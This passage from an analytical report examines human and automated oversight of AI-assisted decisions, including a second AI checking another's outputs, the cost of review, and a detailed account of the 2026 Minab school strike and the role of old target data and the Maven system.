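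Crootof reports that under Hegseth the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions. Hegseth has argued for fewer restraints on troops and a single-minded focus on lethality. Commanders and military lawyers still have the same duties under the law of war, but a lawyer who gets one target file at a time is poorly placed to notice if a quarter of the files rely on old photographs, or to find out months later whom the strikes killed. Those tasks need people whose job isn't tied to the next strike, and the Pentagon took more than a year to recruit them the first time.

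### Recording civilian harm in Britain

An armed force that doesn't record whom it harms can't tell whether a new targeting system harms more people or fewer. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomous targeting. He writes for Action on Armed Violence, a research charity. His earlier article, *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), warned about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The ministry is spending more than £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web" that connects sensors and weapons so that commanders can decide faster.

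The ministry has faced similar criticism before. In 2023, when journalists and researchers challenged its record in Iraq and Syria, it replied that it works hard to minimise the risk to civilians and analyses the mission data from every strike. It has accepted responsibility for one civilian death in the whole campaign against Islamic State, in a drone strike in March 2018, while the US-led coalition to which Britain belonged has accepted responsibility for more than 1,400.

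The counting method probably explains a ratio like that better than Britain's small share of the strikes or the possibility that its pilots were more careful than others, though those could account for some of the difference. Mission data consists largely of video from above, which can't show a family inside a house or under its rubble. A count based on it will be low even if the analysts are honest and thorough. To find the rest, the ministry would need staff who collect accounts from residents, hospitals and local monitors and compare them with its own strike records.

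### Letting a second AI do the checking

The welfare agency could reduce the number of reviewers it needs by having a second AI system read all 1,000 files and pass the doubtful ones to people. The second system wouldn't get tired and would cost far less than 42 reviewers. It might also catch more errors, since people accept many wrong outputs. It would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first system.

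Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The checker flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and also flags 5% of the correct recommendations. In the table's first column, it can detect any of the 100 errors. In the second, half the errors come from an outdated address register that both systems use, and the checker flags none of those.

| | Separate data | Shared register |
|---|---|---|
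| Wrong recommendations flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Right recommendations flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Hours for people to read the flagged files | 42 | 28 |
| Wrong recommendations nobody reads | 20 | 60 |

If the two systems use separate data, about six people can do a job that would otherwise take 42, and only 20 errors get through without a reviewer reading them. That number triples if both systems use the shared register. A manager looking at the workload would prefer the shared register, because the systems agree more often and so leave the reviewers less to do.

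An AI model used to check another can make the same mistakes even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. An organisation that picks the most accurate model available as its checker may therefore be picking one of the least independent.

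An organisation has more control over the data. The checker for a targeting system could work from new satellite images, without seeing the target file, and look for signs of civilian use rather than judge whether the recommendation looks right. Some checks don't need AI. A few lines of ordinary code can hold back any file whose newest photograph is more than a month old.

The organisation should then test the two systems together by planting errors, including some in the data that both use. People also need to read a random sample of the files that both systems passed, because neither system will have flagged them. A human reviewer who reads only what is on the first system's screen is no more independent of its data than a second model would be.

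A checker can take over some of the work of detecting errors by holding cases until a person looks at them, but it can't explain to a court why the agency chose the system or decide that the agency should stop using it.

### When oversight costs more than the system saves

The main objection to these measures is their cost. Suppose that before the agency bought its software, a clerk needed 30 minutes to decide a claim, or 500 hours for 1,000 claims. With the software and a 20-minute review, the work takes 333 hours, which saves a third. With a 20-second review, it saves almost 99%, but about two-thirds of that saving comes from not reading the files. The 20-minute review may save no money once the agency has also paid for the software, the testing, the logs and staff who can work without the system.

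Critics of heavy oversight can fairly say that the old process also had few of these safeguards. Clerks make mistakes, and nobody tested them by planting errors in their files. Slow decisions also hurt people waiting for money. Strict requirements would burden small hospitals most, since they have the fewest specialists, and these hospitals may also benefit most from a good tool.

Not every use needs the full set of safeguards. If a tool only decides which mammograms get a second look, good validation and regular sampling are probably enough, because a false alarm does little harm and a doctor reads every scan anyway. Where a wrong output can cut off somebody's income or kill them, the organisation needs most of the safeguards. If it can't afford them, the use shouldn't go ahead. When an agency declines to pay for reviewers, claimants bear the cost of its errors by losing their benefits.

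That reply needs qualifying, because the old way of working may be worse. Suppose a rural hospital has no radiologist at night, so scans wait until eight in the morning. A CT tool that catches 90% of bleeds and sends those patients to a larger hospital could save lives even though nobody checks its output until the morning. The hospital would still have to validate the tool on its own patients and have a radiologist read every scan the next day, but it would be wrong to refuse the tool just because the night shift lacks full oversight. The welfare agency can't use the same argument, because its clerks can still decide the claims in 30 minutes each, as they did before.

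## The Minab school strike as a test of oversight

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries a New York Times report, places the school on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, a top US target. US forces apparently hit the school because a military database still listed the site as part of the naval base. They also used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets that day, so suspicion soon fell on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings, and most evidence about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

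### The strike and the death toll

When the war began that morning, the school announced that it was closing and staff phoned parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had 30 minutes or less, according to accounts gathered in an Airwars (2026) incident record last updated on 8 October. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, puts the first missile at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the provincial governor gave a time of about 10:45, but Zakeri's time fits better with one mother's memory of a call from a teacher at 11. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area.

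Iran's education ministry counted three missiles. Airwars counts at least two, and Bloomberg's later investigation also gives two, both Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The death toll was disputed for months. Early American reports gave at least 165 or 175, and Iranian officials gave 168. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said that about 40% of the bodies could not at first be identified, which probably explains much of the earlier overcount. Airwars checked the names on the official list against independent sources and initially matched 152. By October it had the names of at least 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, so the remaining disagreement is small. The school taught boys on the ground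 floor and girls upstairs, although many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### What the United States has admitted

President Trump at one point blamed Iran. By 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation, according to an unnamed official quoted in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials who described the same finding. Satellite images and verified videos assembled by The New York Times (2026) also pointed to a precision strike at about the time US forces attacked the naval base.

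In public, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the nearest thing to an official admission so far. In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

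| Claim | Who supports it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The military investigated the strike | Hegseth and Central Command, in public | Confirmed |
| A US missile hit the school | Unnamed officials, images and videos, and in part Cooper's testimony | Very likely, but not formally accepted |
| 156 or 157 people died | An Iranian prosecutor and Airwars, with names | Close agreement |
| The military's data on the site was out of date | Unnamed officials, in reports by several news organisations | Likely |
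| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Unconfirmed |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry | Disputed |

### How the school stayed on the target list

A naval base is a fixed site, so planners would have chosen it in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it was probably on a list of targets that the United States had compiled over decades and Central Command maintained. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

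An intelligence analyst apparently flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Other staff also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

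The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years late. In 2020, Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. There were problems before Minab too, as target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

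The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dates from about the time the analyst noticed the changes and may already have shown some of them. Albergotti mentions new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer would probably notice these only by comparing newer photographs with older ones, because a single picture of a walled building beside a base gives little reason for doubt.

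Cohen reports the most serious allegation in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN). Important databases allegedly contained warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated, but senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the people with the authority to hold the strike knew that the evidence might be out of date.

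Commanders could also have asked for *target vetting*, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for this check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The Pentagon had also dismantled most of its programme for reducing civilian harm. Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* cites NPR reporting that Central Command had one person working on civilian casualties when the war began. ProPublica quotes experts who say that, with the programme sidelined, US plans face little scrutiny before an attack. Mapping where civilians live was part of the programme's work, and the school was easy to find, even appearing in Iranian business listings, though a larger team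 might still not have looked at this building.

### Old data or too much trust in AI

In March, the available evidence suggested that AI was not responsible. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. They said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine sites already identified. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

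In September Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. They blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, describes the over-reliance as using an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

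The March account would clear Maven only if the site was on the target list before anyone used Maven to rank it, and officers checked the site as carefully as they would have without Maven. The first condition seems likely, but nobody has published evidence of the second.

Over-reliance on AI contributed to the deaths only if somebody skipped a check because Maven seemed to make it unnecessary, and that check would have revealed the school. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Analysts had reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, so a few more hours of the same work might have changed nothing. But the analyst who flagged the site in 2019 shows that a person who looked closely could see that something had changed.

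The two accounts are mostly compatible. Old data can explain why the school was on the list, and trust in software why nobody took it off. The accounts differ mainly on whether people would have checked more carefully without Maven. The system's logs could help settle this by showing whether Maven recommended the site, whether its screen displayed the warnings, and how long each reviewer spent on the file.

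A recommendation from Maven would not necessarily have been an independent check on the database. Defense One (2026) explains that Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as the DIA's military databases.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a web search or a closer look at the images could have exposed it. AI may be capable of this, but the military already had computer vision software for comparing satellite images, and reviewers commonly sent it a target only after noticing an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison in this case.

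The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets. None of these accounts connects a specific output from Claude to the school.

### What an explanation would have shown

Suppose that Maven recommended the building and gave a perfectly faithful explanation. The explanation might have been that the official database listed a Revolutionary Guard naval facility there, that known military buildings stood next to it and that a ship with Tomahawks was within range. An officer could have understood all this and still approved the strike. The error was in the database record, and she could have found it without knowing anything about neural networks.

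The strike is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of opaque models. Officers working from a paper list could have made the same mistake, and US forces made comparable ones before Project Maven began. Crootof recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

Maven's poor published scores for recognising objects do not explain the strike either, because the reported failure was that people kept an old label on a building, not that a model misread a picture of it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who sees Minab as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. He complains that automatic targeting misses camouflaged objects, which is a serious weakness on a battlefield but a different problem from the one reported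 at Minab.

Opacity could still have contributed if the screen did not show which database a recommendation came from or whether the software had checked the date. Officers may then have assumed that the software had checked it. A simple, fully understandable program with the same screen would have misled them just as easily.

Showing the date might not have been enough either, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about this problem. A warning has little effect when people can ignore it without consequences and obeying it would slow down an urgent operation. The military could instead have made the software block any strike based on old images until a named senior officer lifted the block and gave a written reason. That officer might still have lifted it, but investigators would know who did so and why.

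### Who could have challenged the target

| Person or group | What they knew or could have found out | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Leave a note, which did not reach the target database |
| Staff at the DIA | Much of the data on Iran was old | Correct the database |
| Reviewers just before the strike | The school appeared in public sources | Flag the site for a closer look |
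| Central Command's civilian-harm specialist | Where civilians lived near targets | Advise commanders, without colleagues to share the work |
| Senior commanders | The warnings about old data, according to CNN | Remove the site or postpone the strike |
| Parents and teachers | It was a school | Nothing, because they did not know it was a target |

The analyst had the crucial information but no power over the target list. Senior commanders controlled the list and, if CNN's sources are right, knew that the data was unreliable, though not necessarily that this building was a school. An effective challenge would have required a way for the analyst's information to affect the commanders' decisions, such as a rule that any analyst's doubt about a site suspends it from the list until somebody resolves the doubt.

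Lack of time is a poor excuse for hitting a fixed site, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. American planners had years to study the building, and people normally review planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti.

Rechecking 1,000 sites in two days without giving up surprise seems feasible, though a defender of the commanders could argue otherwise. If comparing old and new pictures of a site and searching for its name took 15 minutes, 1,000 sites would need 250 hours, or 32 analysts for one eight-hour shift. At an hour per site, it would take 125 analysts. Taking new photographs would add to the work, but Albergotti describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos. Commanders could also have left any still unverified building until the second day, since it could not move.

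### Battle damage assessment and the missing third phase

After a strike, analysts carry out a *battle damage assessment*, which US doctrine divides into three phases. In the first, they establish what the weapon hit and how bad the damage is. In the second, they judge whether the target can still do its job. In the third, which the DIA typically handles, analysts use all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign.

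The early phases worked. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two phases within a week, and that the results indicated US responsibility. But by early July nobody had ordered the third phase. His sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

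A US official told CNN the reason was that the case clearly needed a thorough inquiry by someone outside Central Command and any agency with a role in the strike, and that this inquiry was meant to replace the third phase and could not run alongside it. This makes some sense, because the DIA ran the database and would have been reviewing its own mistake. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead together, with the DIA's work serving as evidence.

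The source has the better argument, mainly because the two reviews serve different purposes. An inquiry into fault can take months, but commanders who are still choosing targets need to know within days what went wrong. Central Command reportedly "locked down" what service members had told the investigators, so that only a handful of officers could see it. US forces kept striking Iran, and the people preparing those strikes could not learn from the interviews.

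Cohen's sources suspect that senior leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-phase assessment by the DIA contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth and the White House were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources' suspicion is hard to verify, but the dismissal alone gives analysts a reason not to volunteer an unwelcome assessment.

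The independent inquiry has not publicly filled the gap. A general from outside Central Command led it and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April. Central Command kept the report because, the US official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. In June, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (KABC, 2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. The findings were still unpublished when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) appeared in Newsweek on 26 November.

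### Central Command's changes

Of the steps in handling the error, detection worked best. The next urgent task was to find other targets with the same fault. If the warnings covered data on Iran generally, the school was probably not the only site that commanders approved using old information. Central Command could have listed every target whose newest image was several years old, suspended those it had not yet struck and checked the others for civilian harm. It has not published the results of any such search.

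According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of corrective changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from open sources, and Central Command has tightened its rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

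Using AI in this way makes sense because software can compare thousands of sites with maps, business listings and new images faster than any team of analysts. Open sources are also useful because they do not depend on the DIA's records. Such a search would have had a good chance of finding the school.

But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a clinic and an analyst removes the building from one day's list, the wrong entry stays in the database until somebody changes it by hand. Another command that uses the same database without Maven's checks could then strike the clinic. This is close to what happened to the analyst's note in 2019, when the correct information was in one system but the wrong entry remained in another.

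Officers may also come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military. If the software finds nine out of ten schools on old target lists, they might approve a strike on the tenth more confidently than before. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To judge that here, they would need to know how often the new checks miss a civilian site. Central Command could find out by running the checks on the old record for Minab and on other places that have changed use since the military last photographed them.

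Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, doubts that the choice between people and machines is the main issue. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, which helps explain why Maven gained these checks only after the strike.

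### Who has answered for the strike

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders make the decision. This makes it harder to blame the software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Yet the published accounts do not name any commander who approved the site or bypassed the warnings, or report that anyone has been penalised.

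Congress is the most obvious body to demand an explanation. In March more than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in Iran and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. About two dozen Democratic senators later asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and how the Pentagon was preventing a recurrence. Cooper's testimony gave them only one cautious word, "correlated". Congress can ask questions but cannot obtain the report, so it has not yet held anybody to account.

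If the allegation about warnings is true, commanders probably breached their legal duty to take every feasible precaution, and the United States probably owes reparation. Convicting a commander of a crime would be much harder, because a commander could know that many records were old without knowing that a particular building might be a school.

In November, Iran's government said it had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The Serbian report *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje zbog napada* (2026) adds that some cases had begun and officials were still registering others. These suits face a high barrier because states are generally immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces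 do in war. Bereaved families and survivors also testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, which PressTV's *'They never came home'* (2026) covered on 30 November. The hearing let them speak in public, but an Iranian court has no practical means of making American officers answer questions.

When asked in July whether he would release the investigation, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." But the military should be able to establish who approved the site, who bypassed the warnings and what they knew at the time, and none of that requires understanding an AI model. Other details may stay uncertain, such as how much each reviewer trusted Maven. Because Republicans lost November's midterm elections, Democrats will lead the congressional committees from January 2027 and will be able to subpoena the report.
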